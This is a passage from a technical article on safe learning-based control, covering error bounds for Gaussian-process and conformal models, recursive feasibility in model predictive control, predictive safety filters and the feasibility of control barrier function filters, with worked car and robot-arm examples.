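Setting $B$ is the main difficulty. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that it cannot currently be derived from typical engineering knowledge. Many implementations set $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4 instead of computing it from the formula. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects the guarantee. They generated 100 functions with known norms, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each and checked whether the band with $\beta = 2$ contained the whole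 function. The band failed to do so for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failures were heavily concentrated in some of them.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function. This algorithm tries only settings that the band shows to be safe.

| How the researchers set the band | Promised failure rate | Runs with a safety violation |
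|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | none | 2,862 |
| From theory, with the true norm of 10 | 1% | 0 |
| From theory, with the norm set to 2.5 | 1% | 1,338 |

The last row is the most worrying for an operator because 13% of runs failed despite a correct theorem and a stated confidence of 99%. Fiedler and colleagues warn that if engineers overestimate the norm, the algorithm can get "stuck", with no new setting that it can prove safe, and that engineers have little idea what a cautious value would be. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data instead. Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm that bases safety on limits on the function's slope and on the noise, which are easier for an engineer to judge.

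The wrong kernel can also invalidate the error bound. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, the researchers generated 50 functions with a length-scale of 0.2 and fitted them with a length-scale of 0.5. The bound failed more often than promised for 6 of the 50 functions at a promised failure rate of 1%, and for 13 at 0.01%. A length-scale that is too short leaves the guarantee intact. When the researchers generated their test functions by a more common method, they found no excess failures, so a bound can pass a simulation study because the test functions were too easy.

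A model can also predict well and still have a poor error bound. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) fitted eight kernels to a simulated plant with two states and counted how many test points fell inside intervals that should contain 95% of them. The share ranged from 27% to 100%, and only the kernel that matched the plant's true quadratic form reached 100%. The popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel predicted more accurately than another kernel, but its intervals contained only 34% of the points, compared with 74.5% for the other kernel. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that badly chosen kernel settings have led to safety violations. It adds that many researchers now fix these settings in advance, though it isn't clear how to choose them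 for a truly unknown function.

### Calibrating on held-out data

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the kind of model or the distribution of the noise. Engineers keep some data out of the fitting, measure the model's errors on it and take a high percentile of those errors as the bound. With 99 held-out errors, the 95% bound is the 95th smallest. If the next error is exchangeable with those 99, meaning it is equally likely to hold any rank among them, it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the bound. With fewer than 19 held-out errors, the method gives no finite 95% bound.

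The method works with neural networks, for which there is often no usable theory, but it guarantees only the failure rate the engineers specify. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which plans with models learned from images, allows a failure rate of 0.1 in two of its tasks and 0.4 in the third, where a bound that is wrong for 40% of predictions would still meet the specification.

Exchangeability is also hard to satisfy in control, because a new controller takes the plant to different states from those in the data. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) notes that such a mismatch lowers the guaranteed probability by a "coverage gap". Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, reduce the gap by giving more weight to calibration points near the planned state. They prove a bound on the remaining gap, but the bound depends on how fast the model's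 errors change between states, which an operator would have to guess.

They tested this on a simulated car that had to leave the region covered by its training data. At first the model's errors exceeded the predicted bound, and they fell back within it only as the car collected new data. In a quadcopter test, the method succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, against 4 of 10 for a planner with no error bound. One of the method's two failures was numerical. The researchers had made the error model less cautious, and they suggest that the predicted error region may need to grow faster to avoid collisions reliably.

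### New conditions and drift

An error bound that was correct when engineers computed it can become false without any change to the model or the software. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated an aircraft that taxis along a runway and uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The network had learned from images taken on clear mornings. In all 20 trajectories, the network's errors stayed tolerable until rain began after 20 seconds, then grew immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

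No reasonable bound would have covered the errors in the rain. Sinha and colleagues explain that a wide bound makes the controller cautious even in good weather, while a narrow one makes it stop using the camera more often. They keep a bound suited to normal conditions and add a monitor that detects when the bound no longer holds. The monitor needs some calibration runs in the new conditions.

Slow drift is harder to notice. In the one-state example, the design with a gain of 0.050 covers growth factors up to 1.05. If wear raises the real plant's factor from 1.01 to 1.06, its state grows by about 1% a step, but the certificate on file does not change. More old data can make this worse, because a large data set gives a narrow bound around the plant as it was when the data were collected, and a smaller drift can then take the plant outside that bound.

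### Why engineers must fix the bound before running the solver

Lowering the error bound until the solver finds a solution also lowers the probability that the bound contains the plant. Suppose the bound comes from 2,000 bootstrap trials, so the 95% value is the 1,900th smallest distance. The problem is infeasible at that value but becomes feasible when an engineer lowers the bound to the 1,200th smallest. About 60% of the trials lie within the new bound, so it has roughly a 60% chance of containing the plant. Relabelling the certificate as 60% is more accurate but still not quite right, because the engineer picked that level after seeing which level made the problem feasible.

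An engineer who always shrinks the bound until the solver succeeds also loses the warning that infeasibility gives, because every plant ends up with a certificate, including those that no available controller can stabilise. Fiedler and colleagues similarly point out that $\beta$ cannot be tuned safely by trial and error, because the trials themselves depend on the band for their safety.

Repeating the whole experiment until the solver succeeds causes a subtler version of the same problem, even if each bound has a 95% chance of being true. Suppose the 5% of bounds that are false are so narrow that they always give a feasible design, while only 20% of the true ones do. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed with a false bound and 190 with a true one, so about 21% of the certificates are false.

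Engineers can legitimately narrow the bound with a better theorem, or with more data if they account for the repeated attempts. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) tested three bounds, each with its own proof, in the same safe control algorithm. The oldest bound gave the worst success rate, and the newest did best once there was plenty of data.

### How risk builds up over many designs

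Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being false. If engineers redesign a controller 20 times, each time with fresh data and a new bound, the chance that at least one bound is false can be as high as $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. This chance depends on the number of separate bounds. Twenty controllers designed from one bound share one risk of up to 5%, but if that bound is false, all 20 certificates lose their basis.

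To keep the total risk at 5%, engineers can give each of the 20 bounds a failure rate of 0.25%. The total is then at most 5% even if the data sets are related. This stricter rate affects each method differently. In the least-squares formula, $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm and a square root, so the bound grows by only about 21%. Conformal calibration needs at least 399 held-out errors instead of 19. With 2,000 bootstrap trials, only five lie beyond the required percentile, so the engineers would need many more trials for a reliable figure.

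A controller that solves a new problem at every step uses up its allowed failure probability much faster. Srinivasan and colleagues plan 15 steps ahead with a failure rate of 0.1/15 per step, which gives 90% confidence for one complete plan if there is no coverage gap. Their guarantee for repeated planning subtracts the first step's failure rate at every solve, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to zero after 150 solves. The controller may still be safe after that, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The bounds that Fiedler and colleagues use avoid this problem because they hold for all inputs and all times at once. Engineers therefore count $\delta$ only once, as long as the kernel, norm and noise limits are correct.

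### What an operator can check

An operator can test the error bound by comparing the model's predictions with new measurements. In the one-state case, the prediction error should be no larger than the error bound times the size of the state, plus an allowance for noise. With 200 independent predictions and a 95% bound, about ten should fall outside. Twenty would be strong evidence against the bound, since chance alone would produce twenty or more less than 1% of the time. Supporting a claim of 95% coverage at 95% confidence takes 59 independent predictions with none outside. Successive steps of one run are not independent, so they provide less evidence. Tests near rest also reveal little, because the state is so small that noise hides the effect of the model error.

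The operator should check each part of the plant separately. Tonini and colleagues also simulated three connected water tanks. The 95% intervals from one of their faster approximate models contained 94.5% of test points overall but only 83.5% for the second tank. If intervals are too narrow, Tonini and colleagues suggest widening them by a factor chosen on held-out data, and recalculating that factor only between runs.

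A lack of constraint violations is weak evidence that the error bound is correct. In the two-state experiment, the controller violated no constraints in any of the 12 rounds, even though the intervals contained only 37% of test points in the first three. An operator who watched only for violations would have trusted a bound that was wrong for most test points in those three rounds.

Every bound also needs a record of when engineers took the data and which states, inputs and conditions it covered, such as load, temperature or road surface. Software can compare the current conditions with that record at every step. If the plant is outside the recorded range, or the data is older than the time the plant is known to take to wear, the operator should treat any solution as uncertified until new measurements support the bound. The record should also include the confidence level, when the engineers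 chose it, and how many bounds they had already tried.

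## Keeping a predictive controller solvable at every step

Even with a perfect model, a predictive controller can reach a state where its optimization problem has no solution. It plans only a short time ahead, and a plan that stays within every limit for that time can still leave the plant in a state where breaking a limit is unavoidable. A controller has recursive feasibility if a solution now guarantees a solution at every later step. Engineers have to build this property into the optimization problem.

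### A warning that comes too late

A car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from an obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s². Its controller chooses a deceleration once a second and plans one second ahead. The controller is set to avoid braking when it can, and its only safety constraint is that the car must not pass the obstacle within that second. The car needs 33.3 m to stop, so a crash becomes unavoidable once it has coasted 6.7 m, which takes 0.33 seconds.

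| Time | Distance left | Speed | Needed to stop | Least distance covered in the next second | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 17 m | Solved: coast |
| 1 s | 20 m | 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 17 m | Solved |
| 2 s | 3 m | 14 m/s | 16.3 m | 11 m | Infeasible |

The last row assumes that the controller brakes fully from 1 s. The car still hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s, roughly 0.2 seconds after the solver reports "infeasible". The report is correct but comes 1.67 seconds too late to prevent the crash. Because this controller decides only once a second, it could have prevented the crash only at the first solve, when coasting met every constraint.

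The course page *Recursive feasibility* describes a similar failure in a plant whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. The plant starts at position −1 with speed 1, and the controller plans three steps ahead. The problem stays solvable with inputs of up to 0.3, but with inputs of up to 0.25 the first solve succeeds and the second fails. In the second case, even the hardest possible braking takes the position to −0.10, 0.55, 0.95 and then 1.10, so the position exceeds its limit at the fourth step, one step beyond the first plan.

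The page also computes the largest set of states in which some permitted action always keeps the plant inside the set. It starts with all the states within the limits, removes those from which no action leads back into the set, and repeats until nothing changes. After five rounds, about 65% of the original area remains. At position −1, the set allows speeds only up to 0.975, so the plant was already bound to violate the limits when the solver found its first plan.

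### Making every plan end in a safe set

Engineers usually keep the problem solvable by constraining where each plan ends. They choose a terminal set $\mathcal{X}_f$ within the limits and a simple terminal controller $\kappa_f$. From any state in the set, $\kappa_f$ must choose a permitted action that keeps the plant in the set. Each plan of $N$ actions must then satisfy $x_N \in \mathcal{X}_f$ as well as the ordinary constraints.

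The proof of recursive feasibility builds the next plan from the old one. Suppose that the solver has found actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ leading through states $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The controller applies $u_0$, and if the model is exact, the plant moves to $x_1$. Now consider the plan

$$u_1,\; u_2,\; \dots,\; u_{N-1},\; \kappa_f(x_N).$$

All but the last of these actions come from the old plan, so they and the states they lead to already meet the constraints. These earlier actions bring the plant to $x_N$, which is in the terminal set, and the last action keeps the plant in that set. So the new problem has at least one solution, although the solver may find a better one. The same argument applies at every later step.

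For the car, the terminal set can contain every state with enough room to stop, meaning that $v^2/12$ is no more than the distance left, and the terminal controller is full braking. With the same one-second horizon, coasting from 40 m is no longer permitted, because it would leave 20 m when the car needs 33.3 m to stop. The gentlest permitted deceleration is 3.8 m/s². After one second at that rate, the car has 21.9 m left and needs all of it to stop, so it brakes fully and stops at the obstacle.

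The argument also depends on the form of the plan. Some controllers save computation with move blocking, which holds each planned action for several steps. If actions 1 and 2 must be equal and actions 3 and 4 must be equal, the shifted plan breaks this rule because it starts with the original actions 2 and 3, which generally differ.

### What the end condition costs

Requiring the plan to end in a terminal set makes the problem unsolvable from more states. In some of them, like the car at 20 m, failure is already unavoidable, and the constraint only makes the warning come earlier. But a terminal set that is too small also excludes safe states. If the car's plan had to end at a standstill, a problem with a one-second horizon would be solvable only at speeds up to 6 m/s, however far away the obstacle was. "No solution" then means that the controller can't reach the terminal set within the horizon.

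Large terminal sets are hard to compute and can slow the solver down. Simon and Löfberg (2016) note in *Stability analysis of Model Predictive Controllers using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* that a terminal set can consist of so many inequalities that the problem becomes too complex for some fast applications.

A longer horizon can replace the terminal set. With three seconds and no end condition, a controller that always brakes as gently as its plan allows would start at 3.2 m/s², leaving the car 21.6 m to stop when it needs 23.5 m. With five seconds, every plan has time after its first action to stop completely from 20 m/s, so the problem stays solvable. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann prove for a class of linear plants that a long enough horizon works from any closed, bounded set of states strictly inside the region where the plant can stay within its limits (*Stability and feasibility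 of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*). But Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues point out that engineers generally can't know how long is enough, and that the problem may take too long to solve with the required horizon (*Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, 2023). The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) gives an example with a five-step horizon where the first five solves succeed and the sixth has no solution.

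### What model error does to the proof

The proof assumes that the plant arrives exactly at the predicted state $x_1$. In the earlier wet-road example, the car missed its predicted state because it slowed more gradually than any model in its uncertainty set predicted. As a result, a problem that was solvable with 36 m left had become infeasible by the time 20 m remained.

The remedy is to plan within tighter limits so that the real plant stays within the true ones. Suppose a plant follows $x_{t+1} = 1.01x_t + u_t + w_t$ and its state must stay between −1 and 1. The disturbance $w_t$, which includes the effect of model error, is never larger than 0.1 in magnitude. The controller takes its planned input and subtracts 0.51 times the state's deviation from the plan, which halves the existing deviation at each step before the new disturbance is added. The deviation is then at most 0.1 after one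 step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it never exceeds 0.2. Engineers call this band around the planned path a tube. To leave room for it, the planned state must stay within ±0.9 at the first step, ±0.85 at the second and ±0.825 at the third. The controller must also reserve about 0.1 of its input range for the corrections.

With these margins, the proof holds again. The old plan kept its second state within 0.85. The disturbance from the first step can shift that state by at most 0.05, so the plant is still within 0.9, the limit for the first step of the new plan. The same calculation works at every later step. The terminal set needs a similar margin so that the terminal controller can bring the plant back into it after a disturbance.

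If the error bound is too wide, the margin takes up all the allowed space. If the disturbance could be larger than 0.5, the margin would eventually exceed the limit of 1, and a controller with a long enough horizon would find no solution from any state. *Once upon a time step* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for recursive feasibility under model perturbations and disturbances.

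If the controller updates its model while running, the updates can also affect feasibility. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) proves that its problem stays feasible if it was feasible at the start and each new uncertainty set lies inside the previous one. Set-membership estimation can meet this condition by intersecting each new set with the old one. A bootstrap bound recomputed from recent data may lie partly outside the old bound, and the proof no longer applies after that update, even if the new bound is more accurate.

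A controller that guards against the worst case within one plan can still fail to find a solution at a later step. Keller (2020), in *Robust MPC infeasible from Dr. Lofberg's example for extreme realizations of w*, asked on a user forum about a robust controller that had become infeasible. Johan Löfberg, a control researcher at Linköping University, replied that nothing in the method ensures recursive feasibility. He added that numerical error can also be the cause, because a solver's answer may break a constraint by a tiny amount, which can leave the next problem without a solution.

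A report of "no solution" after the first step is more informative when the controller has a valid proof of recursive feasibility. It can't happen while the proof's assumptions hold and the solver works correctly, so the operator can infer that something is wrong with the error bound, the measurement, the constraints or the solver.

### Using earlier successes as the terminal set

Learning model predictive control builds its terminal set from experience. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, designed it for tasks that a machine repeats from the same starting state. The controller stores every state it visited in successful runs, along with the cost of finishing the task from there. Each new plan has to end in one of these stored states. Its terminal cost is

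$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the lowest recorded cost of finishing from } x, & \text{if a successful run visited } x,\\ +\infty, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A finite cost is therefore evidence of a known way to complete the task, because the controller has already done so from the state where the plan ends. The proof is the same as before, except that the next recorded action replaces the terminal controller. At the start of a run, the first $N$ actions of an earlier success provide a feasible plan. Rosolia and Borrelli also prove that the cost never rises from one run to the next.

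The guarantee requires an exact model and one successful initial run. The second requirement is arguably mild in many applications, since a race car, for example, can first follow the track at very low speed. An infinite cost at a state means only that no successful run has passed through it. Even a state very close to a recorded one has infinite cost, including when finishing from there would be easy.

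Requiring a plan to end at one of many separate points also makes the problem hard to solve, even for a linear plant. With a linear plant and convex limits, the controller can avoid this difficulty by letting the plan end at any state between the recorded ones. This works because, from halfway between two recorded states, the average of the two recorded actions leads to a point halfway between the next two states. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) and *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) extend this idea to plants with disturbances. Both build sets that the controller can keep the plant inside under any permitted disturbance.

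*Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (2025) replaces the stored states with a learned function $V$ and uses the region where $V(x) \le c$ as the terminal set. A learned controller supplies the appended action. The proof holds only if this controller keeps the plant in the region from every state in it, not just the training points.

### When the learned safe set is only approximate

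Lunardi and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how fast a robot arm's joints can move in each position and still stop within the arm's limits. They then reduced the permitted speed by a safety margin, so the learned set should contain only states from which the arm can stop safely.

Such a set can still fail as a terminal set. The arm may be able to stop from every state in it, but only by passing through safe states that the network left out. A plan that ends in the set may then have no continuation that also ends there, and the next problem becomes infeasible.

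Receding-constraint MPC avoids this by moving the constraint. If the last plan entered the learned set at step 20, the next plan can enter it at step 19 by following the rest of the old plan. The controller requires the next plan to be in the set at that step and uses a penalty to encourage it to end there too. Whenever a later state of the plan falls in the set, the constraint moves to that state. Lunardi and colleagues prove recursive feasibility if the arm can always return to the set within $N$ steps of leaving it and the penalty is large enough. Being able to return to the set is a weaker requirement than being able to stay in it, but they say it is currently just as hard to establish exactly.

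If the constraint reaches the present state without jumping forward, the controller aborts the task and follows a separately computed path to a standstill. The researchers simulated a three-joint arm from 100 random starting positions, with a target close to one joint's limit.

| Controller | Completed | Safely aborted (2% / 10% margin) | Broke a constraint (2% / 10% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end condition | 69 | – | 31 / 31 |
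| Penalty for ending outside the set | 69 | – | 31 / 31 |
| Same penalty, with abort | 70 | 11 / 22 | 19 / 8 |
| Hard end condition, with abort | 70 | 8 / 21 | 22 / 9 |
| Receding constraint, with abort | 77 | 18 / 20 | 5 / 3 |

The penalty alone prevented no violations, so the learned set helped only when leaving it triggered an action. The wider margin turned many violations into safe aborts because the arm was more often in a state from which it could actually stop. The number of completions was the same at both margins.

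The receding controller's abort figures are optimistic because its method leaves one 5-millisecond time step to compute the path to a standstill, which took up to 80 milliseconds. Lunardi and colleagues suggest ways to shorten or avoid this delay but didn't implement them. The controller with the hard end condition had 170 milliseconds and needed at most 100, so its aborts don't have this problem. The simulations also had no model error.

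La Rocca, Lunardi and colleagues found a larger difference in an earlier test on a simulated double pendulum, described in *Safe Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*. The controller with the receding constraint completed 95 of 100 tasks and safely aborted the other five. With an ordinary terminal constraint, it completed 63, aborted 28 and broke a constraint in nine. With neither constraint, it broke a constraint in 68. The solver failed to find a plan an average of 7.5 times per task with the receding constraint, 17.2 times with the terminal constraint and 22.7 times with neither. The researchers think some aborts failed because the solver missed a path that existed, which would be false infeasibility.

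Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, in *Receding-Constraint and Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, compared these learned sets with an exact one. They simulated a four-joint arm among obstacles, running each controller 300 times at each horizon. A controller whose plans had to end at a standstill never broke a constraint, but it reached the target slowly and had the highest cost-function value. Another controller solved many problems in parallel, each requiring the arm to enter the learned set at a different step. It used the solution that entered the set latest, and failed in only 7% of tasks even with a short horizon of 20 steps.

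### Searching for states that lead to failure

Engineers can also leave out the terminal set and test the finished controller. In *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012), Löfberg describes a test that searches for a state where the problem is solvable but the controller's action makes it infeasible at the next step.

For a linear model with linear limits, the constraints at the next step have the form $Ex_{k+1} + FU \le b$, where $U$ is the list of planned actions. The test relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, which implies that this problem has no solution exactly when there are multipliers $\lambda \ge 0$ with

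$$F^\top\lambda = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda^\top(b - Ex_{k+1}) < 0.$$

These multipliers are an infeasibility certificate for the next problem. The search is therefore for a present state and a set of multipliers together, and the action that leads from that state to the next problem must be the one the controller would choose. The controller finds that action by solving an optimisation problem, so the search has one optimisation problem inside another, which is called bilevel programming.

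For the car with no end condition, such a search could return the state with 20 m left at 20 m/s. After one second of full braking, the car has 3 m left and is moving at 14 m/s. It needs at least 11 m in the following second but has only 3 m before the obstacle, so multipliers of one again prove that the next problem has no solution. A complete search that finds no such state proves recursive feasibility for the model. Any state it does find shows a flaw in the design, though the plant may never reach it in normal use.

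In *Safety Verification of Implicitly Defined MPC Feedback Laws*, Holaza, Takács and colleagues (2015) search for a starting state, within a range that engineers choose, from which the controller drives the plant into an unsafe region. They replace the controller's optimization problem with its optimality conditions and use binary variables to mark which constraints are active. This gives a mixed-integer linear program that can be solved in finite time. If no such starting state exists for any step of the horizon, and the terminal set keeps the plant out of the unsafe region, the controller is safe for all time. The method assumes that the plant follows the first plan exactly.

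Here "infeasible" is the desired result, because it means no dangerous starting state exists. A false report of infeasibility caused by a numerical error would therefore certify an unsafe controller. To avoid this, Holaza and colleagues add slack variables that measure how far the unsafe region would have to expand before the plant could reach it. The modified problem always has a solution, and a positive slack shows the plant cannot reach the unsafe region.

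Simon and Löfberg use a similar search to prove stability, and stress that engineers must test recursive feasibility first. They applied it to a fighter aircraft model with move blocking, where the usual proof fails. The search proved stability, and in 1,000 simulations from random states, every run that started with a feasible problem stayed feasible. Their stability test can miss stable designs. In another example, the controller was stable for horizons of 8 steps or more, but the test could prove this only for horizons of 21 or more.

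### Approving a learned action

A predictive safety filter solves the same kind of problem with a different objective. A learned controller proposes an action $u_{\text{learned}}$, and the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{learned}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\;\; g(x_i,u_i) \le 0,\;\; x_N \in \mathcal{X}_f.$$

If the minimum is zero, a safe plan can begin with the proposed action, and the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the closest action that can begin a safe plan. Suppose a learned driver proposes coasting at 20 m/s, and the filter uses the one-second horizon and stopping-distance set from above. At 60 m, coasting leaves 40 m and the car needs 33.3 m to stop, so the filter lets it coast. At 40 m, the filter replaces coasting with a deceleration of 3.8 m/s².

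The constraints are the same as before, so the proof of recursive feasibility still holds whatever action the learned controller outputs. Schoellig and colleagues explain that the terminal set can be small and simple because planning over the horizon enlarges the region from which the filter can certify safety. They also describe a simpler version, model predictive shielding, which simulates one fixed backup controller instead of solving for a plan. This version can reject an action that the full filter would approve, because it tests only one way back to safety.

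Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, argue that a filter can often use a much shorter horizon than good driving would need, since checking that a car can brake to a low speed requires looking only a short way ahead. Their version allows for unbounded noise and for model error, which they assume stays within a known set for all states and actions with a stated probability. They require the plant to meet its limits with a chosen probability instead of always. They formulate the tubes so that the problem stays recursively feasible even though the noise can occasionally push the plant further than any fixed margin allows.

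The filter that Jun and Joa tested in the simulated car park has no terminal set, so the standard proof doesn't apply to it. It had no collisions in 100 scenarios partly because the vehicle model lets the car reach any commanded speed, including zero, within a tenth of a second. The simulated car can therefore stop almost at once from any feasible plan, so the next problem has a solution. A real car that needs several metres to stop could get the late warning described above.

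## When one-step safety constraints conflict

A barrier-function filter checks only the present instant, so it needs much less computation than a predictive filter. It makes the smallest change to a learned action that stops the control barrier function $h$ from falling too fast towards zero, the edge of the safe region:

$$\min_u \|u-u_{\text{learned}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha h(x) \ge 0, \;\; u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}.$$

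Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that engineers choose, called the decay constant or gain. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second and $h$ is 10, $h$ may fall by at most 10 per second, and once $h$ reaches zero it must not fall further. A plant that starts in the safe region and always meets this condition therefore stays there. For many plants $\dot h$ is linear in the action, so the problem is a small quadratic program, with a squared cost and linear constraints.

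### How the decay constant can change the answer

Take the car from the previous section again, 40 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, with a braking limit of 6 m/s². Engineers choose the barrier $h = d - 1.5v$, where $d$ is the distance and $v$ the speed, so the car should stay at least 1.5 seconds from the obstacle. If the car brakes at $a$, then $\dot h = -v + 1.5a$. At this state $h$ is 10, and the condition is

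$$-20 + 1.5a + 10\alpha \ge 0.$$

With a decay constant of 1, the car must brake at at least 6.67 m/s². That exceeds its braking limit, so the program is infeasible, although the car can stop in 33.3 m. With a constant of 2, the program requires no braking.

The higher constant only delays infeasibility. On the edge of the safe region $h$ is zero, so the term containing the decay constant vanishes. The car must then brake at $v/1.5$, which is more than its brakes allow at any speed above 9 m/s. Even if the car braked fully from 40 m, it would briefly be less than 1.5 seconds from the obstacle, so no constant can keep this program solvable until the car stops.

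The barrier $h = d - v^2/12$ is the distance $d$ minus the distance the car needs to stop. Its rate of change is $\dot h = v(a/6 - 1)$, which is zero under full braking. The condition then reduces to $\alpha h \ge 0$, which holds everywhere in the safe region for every positive $\alpha$. In the table, a learned driver always proposes coasting and the filter acts continuously.

| Barrier | Decay constant | Braking required at 40 m | What happens next |
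|---|---|---|---|
| $d - 1.5v$ | 1 | 6.67 m/s² | Infeasible at once |
| $d - 1.5v$ | 2 | None | Infeasible after 0.36 s, with 33.0 m left and 29.2 m needed to stop |
| $d - 1.5v$ | 10 | None | First brakes at 32 m, when the car needs 33.3 m |
| $d - v^2/12$ | 1 | 4 m/s² | Stays feasible, and the car stops in time |
| $d - v^2/12$ | 2 | 2 m/s² | Stays feasible, and the car stops in time |

With the first barrier, the controller reports "no solution" at constants of 1 and 2 while the car can still stop, but at a constant of 10 it finds a solution at the moment a crash becomes unavoidable. With the second barrier, the constant affects only how early the car starts to brake.

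The second barrier assumes a braking limit of 6 m/s², so on the wet road from the first section the program can stay feasible until after it is too late for the car to stop.

### When a solution exists

A barrier condition that is linear in the action has the form $b^\top u \ge c$, where $b$ describes how strongly each input moves the barrier and $c$ is the amount required. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, give feasibility conditions for constraints of this form. With one constraint and unlimited inputs, the program fails only if $b$ is zero and $c$ is positive, which means that the action has no immediate effect on a barrier that is falling too fast. Otherwise the smallest sufficient correction is

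$$u = u_{\text{learned}} + \frac{\max(0,\; c - b^\top u_{\text{learned}})}{\|b\|^2}\, b.$$

With the plain distance $h = d$ as the barrier, $b$ is zero for the car, because braking changes the speed at once but the distance only later. Engineers handle this with a high-order barrier, which applies the decay condition twice. They first form $\dot h + \alpha_1 h = \alpha_1 d - v$, then treat it as a new barrier with its own constant. If $\alpha_1$ is 2/3, the new barrier is $\tfrac{2}{3}(d - 1.5v)$. An engineer who started from the plain distance and chose this ordinary-looking first constant would therefore get the faulty barrier above, multiplied by 2/3.

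Two constraints can conflict even if each has a solution. If the obstacle ahead requires braking of at least 5 m/s² and a lorry close behind allows at most 3 m/s², no braking satisfies both. Kiss and colleagues apply Farkas' lemma, which also underlies Löfberg's search for failing states, to show that constraints $b_1^\top u \ge c_1$ and $b_2^\top u \ge c_2$ have a common solution exactly when

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \lambda_1 c_1 + \lambda_2 c_2 \le 0 \quad \text{for all } \lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0.$$

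For the car and the lorry, multipliers of one leave $5 - 3 = 2$, which breaks this condition. With unlimited inputs, two constraints that each have a solution can conflict only if they push the action in exactly opposite directions.

Actuator limits add constraints of the same kind. With a single input, each barrier condition sets a lower or upper limit on that input. The program has a solution if the largest lower limit is no greater than the smallest upper limit, counting the actuator's own limits.

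Delay and safety margins also affect feasibility. If the brakes respond half a second late, the car at 40 m travels another 10 m at full speed and then needs 33.3 m to stop, with only 30 m left. A filter that evaluates the barrier at the present state would not account for this delay, so Kiss and colleagues evaluate it at the predicted state after the delay. They also add a margin for prediction errors, which shrinks to zero wherever the action has no effect on the barrier. This margin never makes a solvable program infeasible when there is one constraint and inputs are unlimited, but the margins on two opposing constraints add up and can create a conflict.

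### Exact conditions for linear plants

Engineers want to know before operation whether the filter has a solution everywhere the plant will operate. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derived exact conditions for linear plants with linear limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. They group the constraints that act through the same combination of inputs, which reduces each group to a lower and an upper limit on the value of that combination. If the combinations are independent and the actuators can set each one separately, engineers can test each group by itself. They can then use a linear program to check whether a solution exists at every state in a chosen region, and also to select the gains.

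In one example, a body can accelerate at up to 2 in either direction and must obey five constraints on position and velocity. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, one constraint, with a gain of 1, requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, so the filter has no solution. But accelerating at 2 for 1.4 seconds would bring the body to rest at position 0.04 without violating any of the five constraints. At position 1.8 with the same velocity, the body is already on the boundary of that constraint and would need an acceleration of at least 2.8 whatever the gain. No permitted acceleration can prevent a violation from there, so the filter's report of no solution is a true alarm.

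Raising the gain relaxes a constraint only where the gain multiplies a positive number. Mousavi and colleagues prove that if the operating region is bounded, engineers need to check only its corners. A large enough common gain exists exactly when every condition already holds at the corners where the gain multiplies zero. The original region in the example fails this test. The researchers halved the first-stage constants of two position limits, which forces the body to approach those limits more slowly and removes the states that caused the problem from the region. Any common final gain of at least 7/19, or about 0.37, then works. They chose 0.4, which is lower than the original gains of 1 and 2, so the repair came from shrinking the operating region.

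The gain does not matter in another case they study, a plant with unlimited inputs that must stay outside an ellipse. If the filter has a solution throughout the safe region for one positive gain, it has one for every positive gain. Their example uses the barrier $h = x_1^2 - x_1x_2 + x_2^2 - 1$, where $x_1$ is position and $x_2$ is velocity, and the filter has a solution throughout the safe region. Changing the minus sign before $x_1x_2$ to a plus makes the filter fail. At position 1.15 and velocity −0.58, the plant is then on the edge of the ellipse and $h$ is falling at 1 per second, whatever the input.

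Mousavi and colleagues warn that testing several such barriers separately does not show that they are feasible together. Testing them in pairs isn't enough either. Suppose two motors each need at least 1 kW and share a battery that supplies at most 1.5 kW. Any two of these three constraints can be met together, but all three cannot.

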